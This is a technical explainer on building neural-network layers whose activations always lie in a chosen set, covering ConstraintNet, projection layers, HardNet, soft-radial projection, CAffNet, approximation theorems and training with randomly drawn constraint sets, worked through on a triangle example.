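# Constraining an intermediate layer of a neural network to control what its outputs mean

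## What does it mean to constrain an intermediate layer?

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and its output is another list, such as the coordinates of a nose. *Constrained Neural Networks* (2025), the final report of a German Research Foundation (DFG) project, describes the simplest case, in which people supply pairs of inputs and desired outputs. An algorithm then trains the network by adjusting the weights until the function comes close to the desired output for each input.

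The function consists of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list before it, typically by taking weighted sums and applying a simple non-linear function to each sum. The list that a layer produces for a given input is that layer's activation, and the last layer's activation is the network's output. Every layer before the last is an intermediate layer, also commonly called a hidden layer (Wikipedia, *Neural network (machine learning)*).

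Constraining an intermediate layer means building the network so that the layer's activation always lies in a set the designer has chosen. The designer hopes that the outputs, which the network computes from that activation, will then mean what the designer intends. In ordinary training, nobody decides what the numbers in an intermediate layer stand for. The algorithm compares only the final output with the desired one, so a number in the middle of the network may come to track something people have a word for, a mixture of such things, or something with no name.

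### The network as a formula

The whole arrangement fits in one line:

y = d(φ(h(x, s), s)), where φ(z, s) lies in C(s) for every z and every s.

The earlier layers h turn the input x into an activation z, which can be any vector. The constraint layer φ has no weights and maps z to a point in the admissible set C(s). The later layers d compute the output y from that point. The constraint parameter s is a short list of numbers that determines the shape and position of the admissible set, and it can change each time the network runs.

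Suppose a network reads a camera image and returns a braking force, and its designer wants one number in an intermediate layer to be the distance to the car ahead. A radar puts that distance between 28 and 34 metres, so s is the pair (28, 34) and C(s) is the interval between them. The earlier layers may produce −3 or 500, but the constraint layer maps any value into the interval. In the formula, the later layers compute the braking force from this constrained number alone. Many real networks also have connections that skip layers. Any path around the constrained layer is a bypass, which would let the image influence the braking force without passing through the constraint.

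The notation comes from ConstraintNet, which Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*. ConstraintNet applies φ in the final layer, so the constrained vector is itself the output. This output is guaranteed to lie in C(s) for all weights, constraint parameters and inputs, including the random weights before training and inputs unlike anything in the training data. Testing cannot establish such a guarantee, because a test set is finite. Other researchers verify a network after training, by searching for violations of a property or by computing bounds on the output, but Brosowsky and colleagues point out that their design needs no such step for membership in C(s). If φ is moved to the middle of the network, the same guarantee holds for the activation, and what holds for the output y depends on d.

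A hard constraint holds for every input and every setting of the weights because the network's architecture enforces it. Training encourages a soft constraint by penalizing violations, so the trained network can still violate it.

### From a fixed set to one that moves

Constrained layers of a simple kind are already everywhere. The best-known is softmax, which usually sits at the end of a network that sorts inputs into classes. Softmax raises e to the power of each incoming number and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

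σᵢ(z) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_M)).

If the incoming numbers are 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to about 11.11, so the layer returns roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For any incoming numbers, the outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. With three classes, the possible outputs form the inside of a triangle in three-dimensional space, with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The weights of the earlier layers determine where in the triangle a given input lands, but no choice of weights can place it outside.

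That triangle is the same for every photograph and every user. Brosowsky (2023), in *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments*, a doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, counts softmax among the methods that confine a layer to a globally fixed set. Another is a layer that Cui and colleagues built in 2020, which clips predicted steering and acceleration to ranges that are the same for every car and then computes the path a vehicle would follow. For many tasks, a fixed set is too coarse. If a face detector has found a face in the upper left of a picture, for example, a useful constraint on the nose would be a box in that corner. The 2021 version of the ConstraintNet paper, by Brosowsky, Keck and colleagues, presents the constraint parameter s as the step from one range for all inputs to a different range for each. A human expert, a rule-based program or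 a second neural network can supply s, and in a later extension the network computes s itself.

If the set can change, the same input can be paired with several different sets, and only s differs. Brosowsky gives two examples. In a group photograph, a box marks the person whose body posture the network should estimate. In a route planner, the set encodes an instruction to turn left or right.

This is why s appears twice in the formula, once in φ and once as an input to the earlier layers. Suppose the right answer is 6 and the constraint layer places its output some fraction of the way along an interval. The fraction has to be 0.6 if the interval is 0 to 10, but one third if it is 4 to 10. If the earlier layers received only x, they would produce the same fraction for both intervals, and a fraction of 0.6 would give 6 in the first but 7.6 in the second. When they also receive s, they can adjust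 the fraction to the interval. Brosowsky and colleagues feed s in partway through the earlier layers because they reason that a constraint is more abstract than raw pixels and belongs with similarly abstract features. φ must also be differentiable in z, at least piecewise, because training calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, and for weights in the earlier layers that calculation passes through φ.

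### Where the proposal comes from

ConstraintNet came out of work on driver assistance at Porsche and the FZI Research Center for Information Technology in Karlsruhe. In the 2020 paper, Brosowsky and colleagues object that it is hard to prove anything about what a black-box neural network will output, and that the abstractions that form inside it usually mean nothing to a person. Their design mainly addresses the first problem. They make a smaller claim about interpretability, which is that a person can read the constraint ("the nose is somewhere in this box"), and that if a second model produces the box, the combined system has a readable intermediate quantity. That quantity is s, the description of the set, not the activation that lies in the set.

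Brosowsky's thesis, defended in November 2023, goes further. In a few sentences of section 3.3.5, Brosowsky writes that the same construction can in principle constrain the output of intermediate layers, as long as φ stays differentiable. The aim would be to learn hidden values that people can interpret and that agree with explicit relations, for instance with a rule-based model of the same situation. The construction was invented mainly for proof, and here it would also serve interpretability. The mathematics carries over, since the definition of φ doesn't require it to come last, but Brosowsky did not test whether the hidden values would be interpretable. The thesis describes the extensions in that section as "not evaluated in this work", and its closing chapter lists constraining intermediate layers among topics for future research.

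Brosowsky cites a patent application, "Brosowsky 2021a", only for the possibility of constraining intermediate layers, and does not use it to support any claim about what the final outputs would then mean. The thesis's list of patents gives the application as DE10 2021 100 765 A1, filed in German under a title that translates as "Method, system and computer program product for determining safety-critical output values". The title does not mention intermediate layers or interpretation.

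This application is easy to confuse with related filings that have similar titles. The 2019 filing covers the original design with a constrained output. A 2020 filing covers a network that uses extra layers to determine s, and its US counterpart was granted as a patent in September 2025. In that patent, *Method for determining safety-critical output values* (Justia), φ modifies "the last layer or an additional layer" of the network to place the output value in C(s). The quoted phrase could be mistaken for the intermediate-layer proposal, but the part the patent describes as interpretable is again the set, such as a box around a face that is sure to contain the predicted tip of the nose.

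### Three things that "meaning" can stand for

A designer who wants to control what an output means may have any of three different goals, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The most modest goal is to keep the output in a known range. Constraining the final layer guarantees this, so the nose is in the box, and the three class scores are positive and sum to 1. This settles little about what the outputs mean. Softmax outputs always have the form of probabilities, yet Fraunhofer's *Artificial intelligence*, a German research organisation's introduction to safe AI, warns that modern networks are often too certain. It traces this partly to the exponential in softmax, which tends to give the best-supported prediction a disproportionately high score. Being positive and summing to 1 does not make a score of 0.95 a probability in the full sense, which requires such predictions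 to be correct about 95 times in 100.

A stronger aim is for a named component to represent its concept, so that the number labelled "distance" is the distance. This sense is the closest to Brosowsky's remark about intermediate layers. The thesis tests it only at a network's output. Brosowsky trained a model to predict the path of a car in the neighbouring lane. The model returns two paths, each with a probability, named "cut-in" (the car moves over in front) and "passing" (it stays in its lane). In one version, a hard constraint forced the cut-in path to move at least 0.7 metres sideways over three seconds. This increased the average sideways gap between the ends of the two paths from 1.33 to 1.41 metres, while a soft constraint left it at 1.34. Averaged over the full length of the paths, the soft constraint gave the larger gap, at 0.65 metres, compared with 0.61 for the hard constraint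 and 0.58 with no constraint.

These changes are small compared with the effect of the training labels. The labels originally marked a manoeuvre as a cut-in from 3.5 seconds before the lane change. When Brosowsky shortened that to 2 seconds, the gap at the far end fell from 1.33 to 0.96 metres. The shorter labels changed what the "passing" component stood for. In one scene from a model trained with them, a car was 2.2 seconds from cutting in, so "passing" was still the correct label, and the path named "passing" bent towards the lane marking.

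In another scene, a car overtakes in a curve and keeps to its lane. Brosowsky ran the hard-constrained model on this scene with and without the input features that describe the road's shape. With them, the model gave "passing" a probability of 95.8 per cent. Without them, it gave "cut-in" 77 per cent, and neither predicted path followed the road; Brosowsky calls these paths not interpretable. The 0.7-metre constraint held in both runs, as the model's construction guarantees, so the "cut-in" component satisfied its constraint without describing a cut-in. This is only one scene, the constraint applied to an output layer, and the lack of road geometry handicapped the model. Still, it is hard to see why a constraint of this kind would work better further from the output, where no label specifies the correct value.

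The third wish is for the behaviour to have a wanted property, usually safety. Constrained output layers have their best results here. For a controller that follows the car ahead, Brosowsky used the current situation to compute an upper limit on the acceleration that the network may output. The limits come from an extension of responsibility-sensitive safety, a formal model of what counts as a safe distance. In the simulator, all three kinds of constrained network had a crash rate of zero throughout. One was ConstraintNet, and the others clipped the network's output to the limit or moved it to the nearest permitted value, so the result is due more to the safe sets than to any one way of enforcing them.

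The safety argument for those networks does not depend on what any number inside them stands for. The network's construction guarantees that the acceleration it demands is in the permitted set. A separate proof about cars, with its own assumptions about braking and reaction, shows that a car that keeps to such accelerations does not run into the one in front. Markolf and Stursberg (2023), in *Tailored Output Layers of Neural Networks for Satisfaction of State Constraints*, make a similar argument for a wider class of controlled systems. They design the output layer so that the system's state never leaves a control-invariant ellipsoid, meaning that from any point inside the ellipsoid, some permitted control action keeps the state inside.

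Both proofs start from the number the machine receives. When the constraint is on an intermediate layer, that number is the output of d, so the proof must first account for what d does.

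## How can a layer be built so that its output always lies in the set?

A constraint layer φ determines where it sends a vector z, and it also affects how the earlier layers learn. During training, the gradient (the rates at which the error changes with φ's output) is multiplied by φ's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output coordinate changes with each coordinate of z. If a small change of z in some direction doesn't change the output, the resulting gradient has no component in that direction, so the earlier layers get no signal about it.

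The examples below use the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) as the set. It is also the set of points that satisfy y₁ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 0 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4. Some constructions start from the corners and others from the inequalities, which explains much of the difference in how much computation they need in more than two dimensions. Most of these layers were originally placed at the network's output.

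### Mixing the corners

Brosowsky and colleagues start from the corners. Their main construction covers convex polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes without dents, such as triangles, boxes and pyramids. Every point of such a shape is a weighted average of its corners, with weights that are at least 0 and sum to 1. Softmax turns any list of numbers into weights of this kind, so the earlier layers only have to produce one score per corner. The constraint layer then computes

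φ(z, s) = σ₁(z)·v₁(s) + … + σ_M(z)·v_M(s),

where v₁(s) to v_M(s) are the corners. In the triangle, the scores 0, 0.69 and 0 give the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the output is 0.25·(0, 0) + 0.5·(4, 0) + 0.25·(0, 4) = (2, 1). If s shifts the triangle ten units to the right, the same scores give (12, 1).

Differentiating the formula gives ∂φ/∂zᵢ = σᵢ(z)·(vᵢ − φ). Raising a score therefore moves the output towards that score's corner, at a rate equal to the corner's current weight times the remaining distance. At (2, 1), the rate for the second score is (1, −0.5). With scores of 0, 10 and 0, the output is about (3.9996, 0.0002), and the rate for the second score is only about (0.0004, −0.0002). The rates for the other two scores are similarly small, because their corners have almost no weight. If the output is wrongly close to a corner, training is therefore slow to move it away.

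Softmax weights are never exactly 0 or 1, so the output can come as close as you like to a side or a corner but never reaches it. (In computer arithmetic a tiny weight can round to zero, in which case its gradient is zero too.)

For a triangle the cost is three exponentials and a weighted sum. A box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, however, which makes 1,024 for ten dimensions and more than a million for twenty, and an intermediate layer may have hundreds. Brosowsky and colleagues have a way round this when the coordinates fall into groups with separate constraints: each group gets its own small φ, and the layer joins the results. A ten-dimensional box then needs only ten intervals, each with the formula

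lower + (upper − lower)·sig(z), where sig(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When inequalities tie many coordinates together, no such split exists, and somebody has to compute the corners from the inequalities. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, point out that this conversion can become expensive as the dimension and the number of constraints grow.

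### Curved, unbounded and combined sets

The same idea works for any set that a differentiable formula can sweep out. For a sector of a circle, a slice of pie with centre (x_c, y_c), radius R and opening angle Ψ, Brosowsky and colleagues use one number for the distance from the centre and one for the angle:

φ(z, s) = (x_c, y_c) + r·(sin ϕ, cos ϕ), with r = R·sig(z₁) and ϕ = Ψ·(sig(z₂) − 0.5).

Here s consists of x_c, y_c, R and Ψ. When z₁ and z₂ are both 0, the output is halfway from the tip to the arc, along the middle of the slice. The sigmoid flattens on both sides of 0, so gradients shrink near the arc and the straight sides. They also shrink near the tip, where changing the angle hardly moves the point.

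If the set is a half-line, meaning all numbers above a threshold b, the layer can use φ(z, s) = b + exp(z). For a distance that must exceed 28 metres, z = −5 gives 28.007, z = 0 gives 29 and z = 5 gives about 176. The derivative with respect to z is exp(z), which equals the amount by which the output exceeds b. Training can stall when the output is close to b, because the derivative approaches zero there, and can become unstable when the output is far above b, because the derivative grows without limit.

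When a layer enforces several constraints one after another, a later step can undo an earlier one. For example, moving the point (5, −1) straight up to satisfy y₂ ≥ 0 gives (5, 0). Moving that to the nearest point with y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4 gives (4.5, −0.5), where y₂ is negative again. Brosowsky and colleagues instead find a formula for the intersection of the constraints. In their face experiments, both eyes must lie between the left edge l and the right edge u of a box, and one eye must lie to the left of the other. The pairs of horizontal positions that satisfy both rules form a triangle with corners (l, l), (l, u) and (u, u), so the softmax formula applies again. For the heights of the nose and the two eyes, the shape is a pyramid. This method takes little compute, but a person has to work out the shape first.

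One proposed method for a set with dents or gaps is to cut it into triangles, predict one point in each, and use an extra softmax to estimate which triangle contains the right answer. At the output, a network can return all the points with their probabilities. This is harder in the middle of a network, because the later layers take a single vector as input, and the average of two points in the set may lie outside it. Suppose a second triangle has corners (6, 0), (10, 0) and (6, 4). The average of (2, 1) in the first triangle and (7, 1) in the second is (4.5, 1), which lies in neither. Picking the point in the more probable triangle avoids this problem, but the layer's output jumps whenever the choice of triangle changes.

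### The nearest point

The obvious alternative to sweeping out the set is to let the earlier layers produce a point anywhere in the plane and correct it if necessary. Euclidean projection replaces z by the nearest permitted point:

φ(z, s) = the y in C(s) that minimises ½‖y − z‖².

Projection sends (4, 2) to (3, 1) on the slanted side of the triangle, and (5, −1) to the corner (4, 0). A point already inside, such as (2, 1), stays where it is. The output can therefore be any point in the set, including its boundary, but every point that starts outside ends up on the boundary.

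Ordinary networks already contain many such projections. ReLU, the most common non-linear function in intermediate layers, replaces every negative number with zero. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) points out that this is a projection onto the set of vectors with no negative entries. A projection onto a general polytope has no such simple formula, so the layer has to solve an optimisation problem for every input.

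Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, turned such problems into network layers. Their layer solves a quadratic program, returning the vector y that minimises ½yᵀQy + qᵀy subject to Ay = b and Gy ≤ h. Projection is the special case in which Q is the identity matrix and q = −z. They designed the layer to go anywhere in a network, including between hidden layers. All its matrices and vectors can depend on the previous layer or be weights learned in training. In one experiment, the layer's constraints were learned from examples of unsolved and solved 4×4 Sudoku grids, and the network learned to solve the puzzles without being given the rules.

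To train through the layer, one needs the derivative of the solution of an optimisation problem. Amos and Kolter get it from the conditions that any solution must satisfy, called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker or KKT conditions. At z = (4, 2) only the slanted side of the triangle matters, and the conditions reduce to

y − z + λ·(1, 1) = 0 and y₁ + y₂ = 4.

The first says that the output differs from z only by a push at right angles to the side, with strength λ. The solution is y = (3, 1) with λ = 1. If z now changes by a small amount dz, both equations must still hold, so

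dy − dz + dλ·(1, 1) = 0 and dy₁ + dy₂ = 0.

Solving these gives dy₁ = (dz₁ − dz₂)/2 and dy₂ = −dy₁. The output therefore moves by the same amount as z when z moves parallel to the side, and does not change when z moves directly towards or away from it.

With more sides and dimensions, the same step requires solving a larger system of linear equations. This method is called implicit differentiation. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) contrasts it with unrolling, which differentiates through every step the solver took. Amos and Kolter decided against unrolling because it makes the network much larger and because the steps that enforce constraints can be hard to differentiate.

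The solver takes most of the computation. The usual kind, as Brosowsky explains, is an interior-point method. It adds a penalty that grows without limit near the boundary, finds the best point, weakens the penalty and repeats, so that the answers approach the true solution from inside the set. Each round solves a linear system, and factorising the system's matrix takes time proportional to the cube of its size. Amos and Kolter reuse the last factorisation for the gradient, so the backward pass adds almost no computation. According to *Efficient differentiable quadratic programming layers* (2021), they also concede that the layer may be impractical for a moderate to large number of variables. Agrawal and Amos (2019), in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*, widened the range of sets to include round ones as well as flat-sided ones. A user writes a convex problem in a modelling language,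 and the software converts it to a standard form, solves it and differentiates the result.

*Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) uses Dykstra's algorithm, which suits graphics processors better. The algorithm projects onto one inequality at a time, which has a simple formula, and carries forward a record of each correction. This record makes the projections converge to the nearest point that satisfies all the inequalities, whereas repeated projections without it converge to a point that satisfies them all but is not necessarily the nearest.

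None of this restores the directions that the Jacobian removes. Suppose the right answer for an input is (2.5, 0.5) and the raw point is (4, 2), which projects to (3, 1). Moving the output along (−0.5, −0.5), into the triangle, would reduce the error, but the Jacobian removes that direction, so the earlier layers get no gradient from this example. The problem is worse at a corner. Small changes to the raw point (5, −1) in any direction leave the output at (4, 0), so the whole Jacobian is zero.

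Rashwan and colleagues replace the true Jacobian with a surrogate that removes only the direction between the raw point and its projection. Suppose the output (4, 0) ought to move left along the bottom side. The true gradient for the raw point (5, −1) is zero, but the surrogate moves that point down and to the left. Once the raw point has passed underneath the corner, its nearest permitted point lies on the bottom side and the output begins to move. Rashwan and colleagues prove that a small enough step with the surrogate leads to the same output as a step with the exact gradient. However, if the output ought to move straight inwards from the middle of a side, the surrogate gradient is also zero.

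### A formula in place of a solver

Min and Azizan avoid the solver for many flat-sided sets. Their method, HardNet, takes constraints of the form b_l ≤ Ay ≤ b_u, where each row of the matrix A describes a pair of parallel limits, and all three quantities may change with the input. The layer computes

φ(z) = z + A⁺·[ReLU(b_l − Az) − ReLU(Az − b_u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Each ReLU computes how far z exceeds a limit. The pseudoinverse A⁺ converts these excesses into a correction that sets the value of every violated constraint exactly to its limit and leaves the value of every satisfied constraint unchanged. The output can lie on the boundary of the set or in its interior.

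The formula needs the rows of A to be independent, meaning that no row is a combination of the others, so A can have no more rows than dimensions. The triangle's three sides give the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third is the sum of the first two, so AAᵀ has no inverse. A more general definition of the pseudoinverse still applies, but for z = (4, 2) it gives about (3.33, 1.33), whose coordinates sum to 4.67, which is outside the triangle. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the same kind of failure.

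Dropping a side of the triangle does not help much. With only y₂ ≥ 0 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4, HardNet sends (4, 2) to (2, 2). It has to keep y₂ at 2 because the point already satisfies y₂ ≥ 0, so it lowers y₁ until the sum is 4. The result happens to be in the triangle, though not at the nearest point. But (5, 5) goes to (−1, 5), which violates the dropped constraint, y₁ ≥ 0.

The method is ideal for a box, because A is then the identity matrix and the formula reduces to clipping each coordinate to its range. In general, if A changes with s, the layer has to invert AAᵀ for each input. If s only shifts the limits, the layer can compute A⁺ once and reuse it.

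As with projection, the gradient reaching the earlier layers can be zero. This happens if the change that would reduce the error is a combination of the rows of the violated constraints. Min and Azizan show this in a small simulation with two outputs, the second of which must not exceed 0.9. Training on a single example with a step size of 0.01 got stuck at a zero gradient. Raising the step size to 0.1 fixed this, as did adding a second example, whose gradient changed the shared weights. They argue that the problem is rare in practice, when each training step averages over many examples. Millions of networks with ReLU train well even though ReLU loses directions in the same way, which supports their argument to some extent. The argument is weaker if nearly every raw point lies outside the set, as can happen when C(s) is small.

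### Scaling along a ray

Another way to bring an outside point into the set is to choose a fixed point u₀ inside the set, called the anchor, and move the outside point straight towards it until it reaches the boundary. This is hard radial projection, which the existing RAYEN layer uses. If the anchor is (1, 1) and the outside point is (4, 2), the direction from the anchor to the point is (3, 1). The line between them crosses the slanted side halfway from the anchor to the point, so the output is (1, 1) + 0.5·(3, 1) = (2.5, 1.5).

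Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, give the fraction for any flat-sided set with inequalities aᵢ·y ≤ bᵢ:

α = the smaller of 1 and the minimum of (bᵢ − aᵢ·u₀) / (aᵢ·(z − u₀)),

where the minimum runs over the inequalities whose denominator is positive, that is, the sides the line is heading towards. For m inequalities in n dimensions this takes on the order of m·n operations, with no solver and no matrix inverse. A ball has a formula too, and for other convex sets a search along the line finds the crossing point.

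Hard radial projection sends every outside point on the same line to the same place. The point (7, 3), twice as far from the anchor as (4, 2), also gives (2.5, 1.5), so the gradient along the line is zero. Schneider and Kuhn remove this defect by stopping short of the boundary. If q(z) is the hard radial projection, their layer computes

p(z) = u₀ + r(‖z − u₀‖²)·(q(z) − u₀),

where r rises smoothly from a small positive value towards 1 without reaching it. One of their choices is r(ρ) = ε + (1 − ε)·ρ/(ρ + λ). With ε = 0.1 and λ = 10, the point (4, 2) goes to about (1.83, 1.28) and (7, 3) to about (2.23, 1.41), so the two remain distinct. Schneider and Kuhn prove that p matches the points of the whole space one to one with the interior of the set, and that its Jacobian loses no direction wherever it exists.

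The output can still respond to movement of the raw point in a given direction, but only very weakly. As the raw point moves outwards through (4, 2), the output moves 0.225 times as fast. At (31, 11), which is on the same line but ten times as far from the anchor, the ratio is about 0.0009. Schneider and Kuhn acknowledge this weakening and show that no permitted choice of r rules it out in general.

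Every method so far has a weakness at the boundary because a layer either cannot reach the boundary or loses at least one direction there. To see why, suppose φ sends some z exactly to a point on a side, and the Jacobian there loses no direction. Then some small change of z would move the output through the side and out of the set, which φ is built to prevent. Softmax, the sigmoid, the exponential and soft-radial projection reach only the interior. Euclidean and hard radial projection, HardNet and, as shown later, CAffNet can all reach the boundary. Brosowsky notes that the outputs of φ typically fill either C(s) or its interior.

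Which method is better depends on where the right answers lie. If the best acceleration is often the highest one permitted, an interior method has to produce larger and larger raw numbers to get closer to it. Schneider and Kuhn give a bound on the remaining gap when the size of the raw vector is limited. With the values above and raw points no more than 10 units from the anchor, the output on the line through (4, 2) stops about 0.13 units short of the side.

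Soft-radial projection also moves points that were already in the set. For example, (2, 1) becomes about (1.18, 1). This makes it unsuitable for correcting a network that has already been trained, and Schneider and Kuhn intend it only for networks trained with the layer in place. A set that moves with s needs a new anchor each time, preferably well away from the sides. For a triangle, the average of the corners works. When only the size of the set changes, rescaling avoids this. To allocate a taxi fleet of varying size, Schneider and Kuhn divide by the fleet size, apply the layer to a fixed set, and multiply the result by the fleet size.

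Radial methods have a further drawback in wide intermediate layers, because one out-of-range coordinate pulls all the others toward the anchor. If every coordinate must lie between −1 and 1, the anchor is 0, and one coordinate has the raw value 10, hard radial scaling divides the entire vector by 10. A coordinate of 0.5, which was already within bounds, becomes 0.05, whereas clipping would leave it unchanged. Rashwan and colleagues face the same problem when they move a permitted point in a learned direction and shorten the step to stay inside the set. They therefore sort the constraints into groups that share no variables and compute a separate scaling factor for each group.

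### Trying every combination of sides

CAffNet, the method of Zhao and colleagues, handles any number of flat-sided constraints Ay ≤ b, including redundant ones. It uses two raw vectors, f and w. If f satisfies the constraints, the layer returns it. If not, the layer goes through combinations γ of the constraints, with at most as many in each as there are output dimensions, and computes a candidate for each:

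P_γ = f − A_γ⁺(A_γ f − b_γ) + (I − A_γ⁺A_γ)·w.

The first part projects f onto the place where all the constraints in γ hold with equality, such as the line through one side or the corner where two sides meet. The last part uses w to move the candidate along that line. The layer discards candidates that violate any constraint and returns the remaining candidate nearest to f. Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one candidate always satisfies every constraint, provided the set is not empty.

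The triangle has six combinations of sides, three single sides and three pairs. For f = (4, 2) and w = 0, the single sides give (0, 2), (4, 0) and (3, 1), and the pairs give the three corners. All six points are permitted, and (3, 1) is the nearest to f, which is also the result of Euclidean projection. With w = (−0.5, 0.5), the candidate on the slanted side moves to (2.5, 1.5), and the layer returns that point. Training can therefore adjust where on a side the output lands. It still gets no signal for moving the output inwards, because as long as f stays outside the triangle, changing f or w cannot move the output off the boundary.

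Choosing the nearest candidate can also make the output jump when w changes slightly. With w = (−0.99, 0.99), the layer returns (2.01, 1.99). With w = (−1.01, 1.01), the sliding candidate is slightly further from f than the corner (4, 0) is, so the layer returns the corner. Zhao and colleagues warn that their controller's commands may be discontinuous for this reason. If the layer is an intermediate one, the input to the later layers jumps too.

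The main drawback is the number of combinations. A ten-dimensional box has 20 one-sided constraints, which make 616,665 combinations. (Clipping is enough for a box, so this example only illustrates the count.) A reduced version, CAffNet-Lite, keeps only the single constraints and the largest combinations. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026) proves that this version still satisfies every constraint, but it has 184,776 combinations for the same box. CAffNet is therefore best suited to small numbers of outputs with awkward constraints. A hidden layer with hundreds of coordinates is far too large for it unless the constraints involve only a few of them.

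### A finite set of points

C(s) can also be a list of separate points, called a codebook. The constraint layer measures the distance from z to each entry and replaces z with the nearest one. If the codebook is the triangle's three corners, (4, 2) becomes (4, 0), which is 2 away, while the other two corners are about 4.5 away. This is the tightest kind of constraint, because the later layers receive only one of three vectors.

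The layer is piecewise differentiable, as Brosowsky's definition of φ requires, but its output is constant within each piece, so the derivative there is zero and training through the layer is impossible. The usual remedy is a straight-through estimator, which Rashwan and colleagues mention as a relative of their surrogate. It uses the nearest entry in the forward pass, then copies the gradient from the layer's output to z in the backward pass, as if the layer had returned z unchanged.

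Suppose the right entry is (0, 4). At the output (4, 0), moving up and to the left reduces the error, so the copied gradient shifts z that way, say by (−0.8, 0.8) per step. After one step, z is (3.2, 2.8) and the output is still (4, 0). After two steps, z is (2.4, 3.6), which is nearer to (0, 4), so the output switches. The method worked here because the direction from one entry to the other was also a good direction for z, which isn't guaranteed in general. The copied gradient describes how the error changes near the chosen entry, and the error at a distant entry may be different.

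### What the approximation theorems prove

A constraint that holds for all weights could severely limit what the network can compute. For example, a layer that always returns (1, 1) satisfies the triangle constraint but is useless. Universal approximation theorems address this concern. The classical theorems show that, for inputs from a closed and bounded region, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The question is whether this still holds after adding φ, for continuous functions that satisfy the constraint.

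Min and Azizan prove that if a family of unconstrained networks can approximate some class of functions, then the same networks followed by HardNet's layer φ can approximate every function in that class that obeys the constraints. They assume that the inputs come from a closed and bounded region, that the constraints can be satisfied for every input, and that the constraint matrix A has independent rows and varies continuously with the input.

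The proof compares the error before the correction (the raw error) with the error after it (the final error). Since the target satisfies the constraints, the raw output can exceed a constraint's limit by no more than its value for that constraint differs from the target's. The correction is therefore no larger than ‖A⁺‖·‖A‖ times the raw error, where the double bars measure how much a matrix can stretch a vector. The final error is then at most 1 + ‖A⁺‖·‖A‖ times the raw error. This factor is bounded under the assumptions, so making the raw error small enough makes the final error small too. The correction can still increase the error. For example, with the two sides used earlier, if the target is (4, 0) and the raw output is (4, 2), the error is 2 before the correction and about 2.8 after it.

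Euclidean projection onto a convex set never increases the error. For the target (2, 1), the raw point (4, 2) is off by about 2.2 and its projection (3, 1) by only 1. Min and Azizan use this to prove a similar theorem for any convex set that changes with the input. Their theorem guarantees that the network is close to the target on average over inputs, so it may still be far off on a small fraction of them, although it obeys the constraint there too. They also show that a ReLU network is wide enough if its width equals the number of inputs plus one, or the number of outputs if that is larger.

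Zhao and colleagues reach the same conclusion for CAffNet without assuming independent rows, so their theorem covers the triangle. They assume that A and b are continuous and that the permitted set is never empty. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* extends the property to CAffNet-Lite. Schneider and Kuhn prove that soft-radial projection can approximate any continuous function into the set to within a fixed error at every input, even if the function touches the boundary. They first shift the target function slightly inwards, then reverse p to find the raw vectors that would produce it, and approximate those vectors with an ordinary network. Their theorem assumes one fixed convex set, so it does not directly cover a set that changes with s. None of these theorems applies to a codebook, because a codebook isn't convex.

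These results all show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that the network can be small. They also concern constrained outputs, where it is useful that the network can still compute any permitted answer.

The same results, applied to an intermediate layer, show that the earlier layers and φ together can produce almost any arrangement of activations inside C(s), whether or not it matches what the designer intended. With soft-radial projection, for example, p is one to one and its inverse is continuous, so the later layers could learn to approximate that inverse and recover the raw vector z. Every activation would still lie in the triangle, but the later layers could compute whatever they would have computed without the constraint.

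## How is such a network trained, and what does the constraint cost?

A network with a constraint layer needs a constraint parameter s for every training example, and ordinary data sets do not contain one. A collection of face photographs includes the image x and the nose's true position y, but no box or triangle. Brosowsky and colleagues therefore draw s at random during training and use y to decide which draws are allowed.

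### Drawing a set for every example

The weights start at random values. The training program then repeats these steps for one small batch of examples after another:

1. For each example, draw s at random from the constraint parameters whose set contains the true answer, that is, from {s : y lies in C(s)}.
2. Feed x and a description of s, written g(s), to the earlier layers, which compute z.
3. Apply φ to get the output φ(z, s), which lies in C(s).
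4. Measure the error between this output and y, and average it over the batch.
5. Change all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the average error.

Apart from the random draw and the extra input g(s), training is standard. Each example gets a new set every time it is used, so the network trains on the same photograph with many different boxes but the same true answer. Brosowsky mentions that sets without the true answer could also be useful, because they would teach the network to return the nearest permitted point, but recommends drawing only sets that contain it.

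Because the sets are drawn at random, the earlier layers must receive s as input. Otherwise, training can only reach a compromise between the sets, which leaves errors that more training cannot remove. In the earlier example, the right answer is 6. If the intervals 0 to 10 and 4 to 10 are equally common, the fraction with the lowest squared error is about 0.53, which gives 5.3 in the first interval and 7.2 in the second.

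For images, g(s) is a stack of planes, one for each number in s. Every pixel in a plane is set to that number times a scaling factor. Brosowsky found that the scaling mattered for training to converge. The corners of a polytope also need a fixed order. Otherwise the network would have to learn that six lists of corners describe the same triangle.

A projection layer doesn't force the earlier layers to use s. If their raw point is already the true answer, projecting it onto any set that contains it leaves it unchanged. The earlier layers can therefore ignore g(s) and still be right, which matters in one of the experiments below.

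### When the constrained layer is hidden

If φ sits in the middle of the network, gradients still flow back through the later layers, then φ, then the earlier layers. But y is now the true value of the final output, and there is no true value for the activation, so the program can no longer determine which sets are valid in step 1. Step 4 compares only the final output with y, so the error can be small regardless of what the activation represents.

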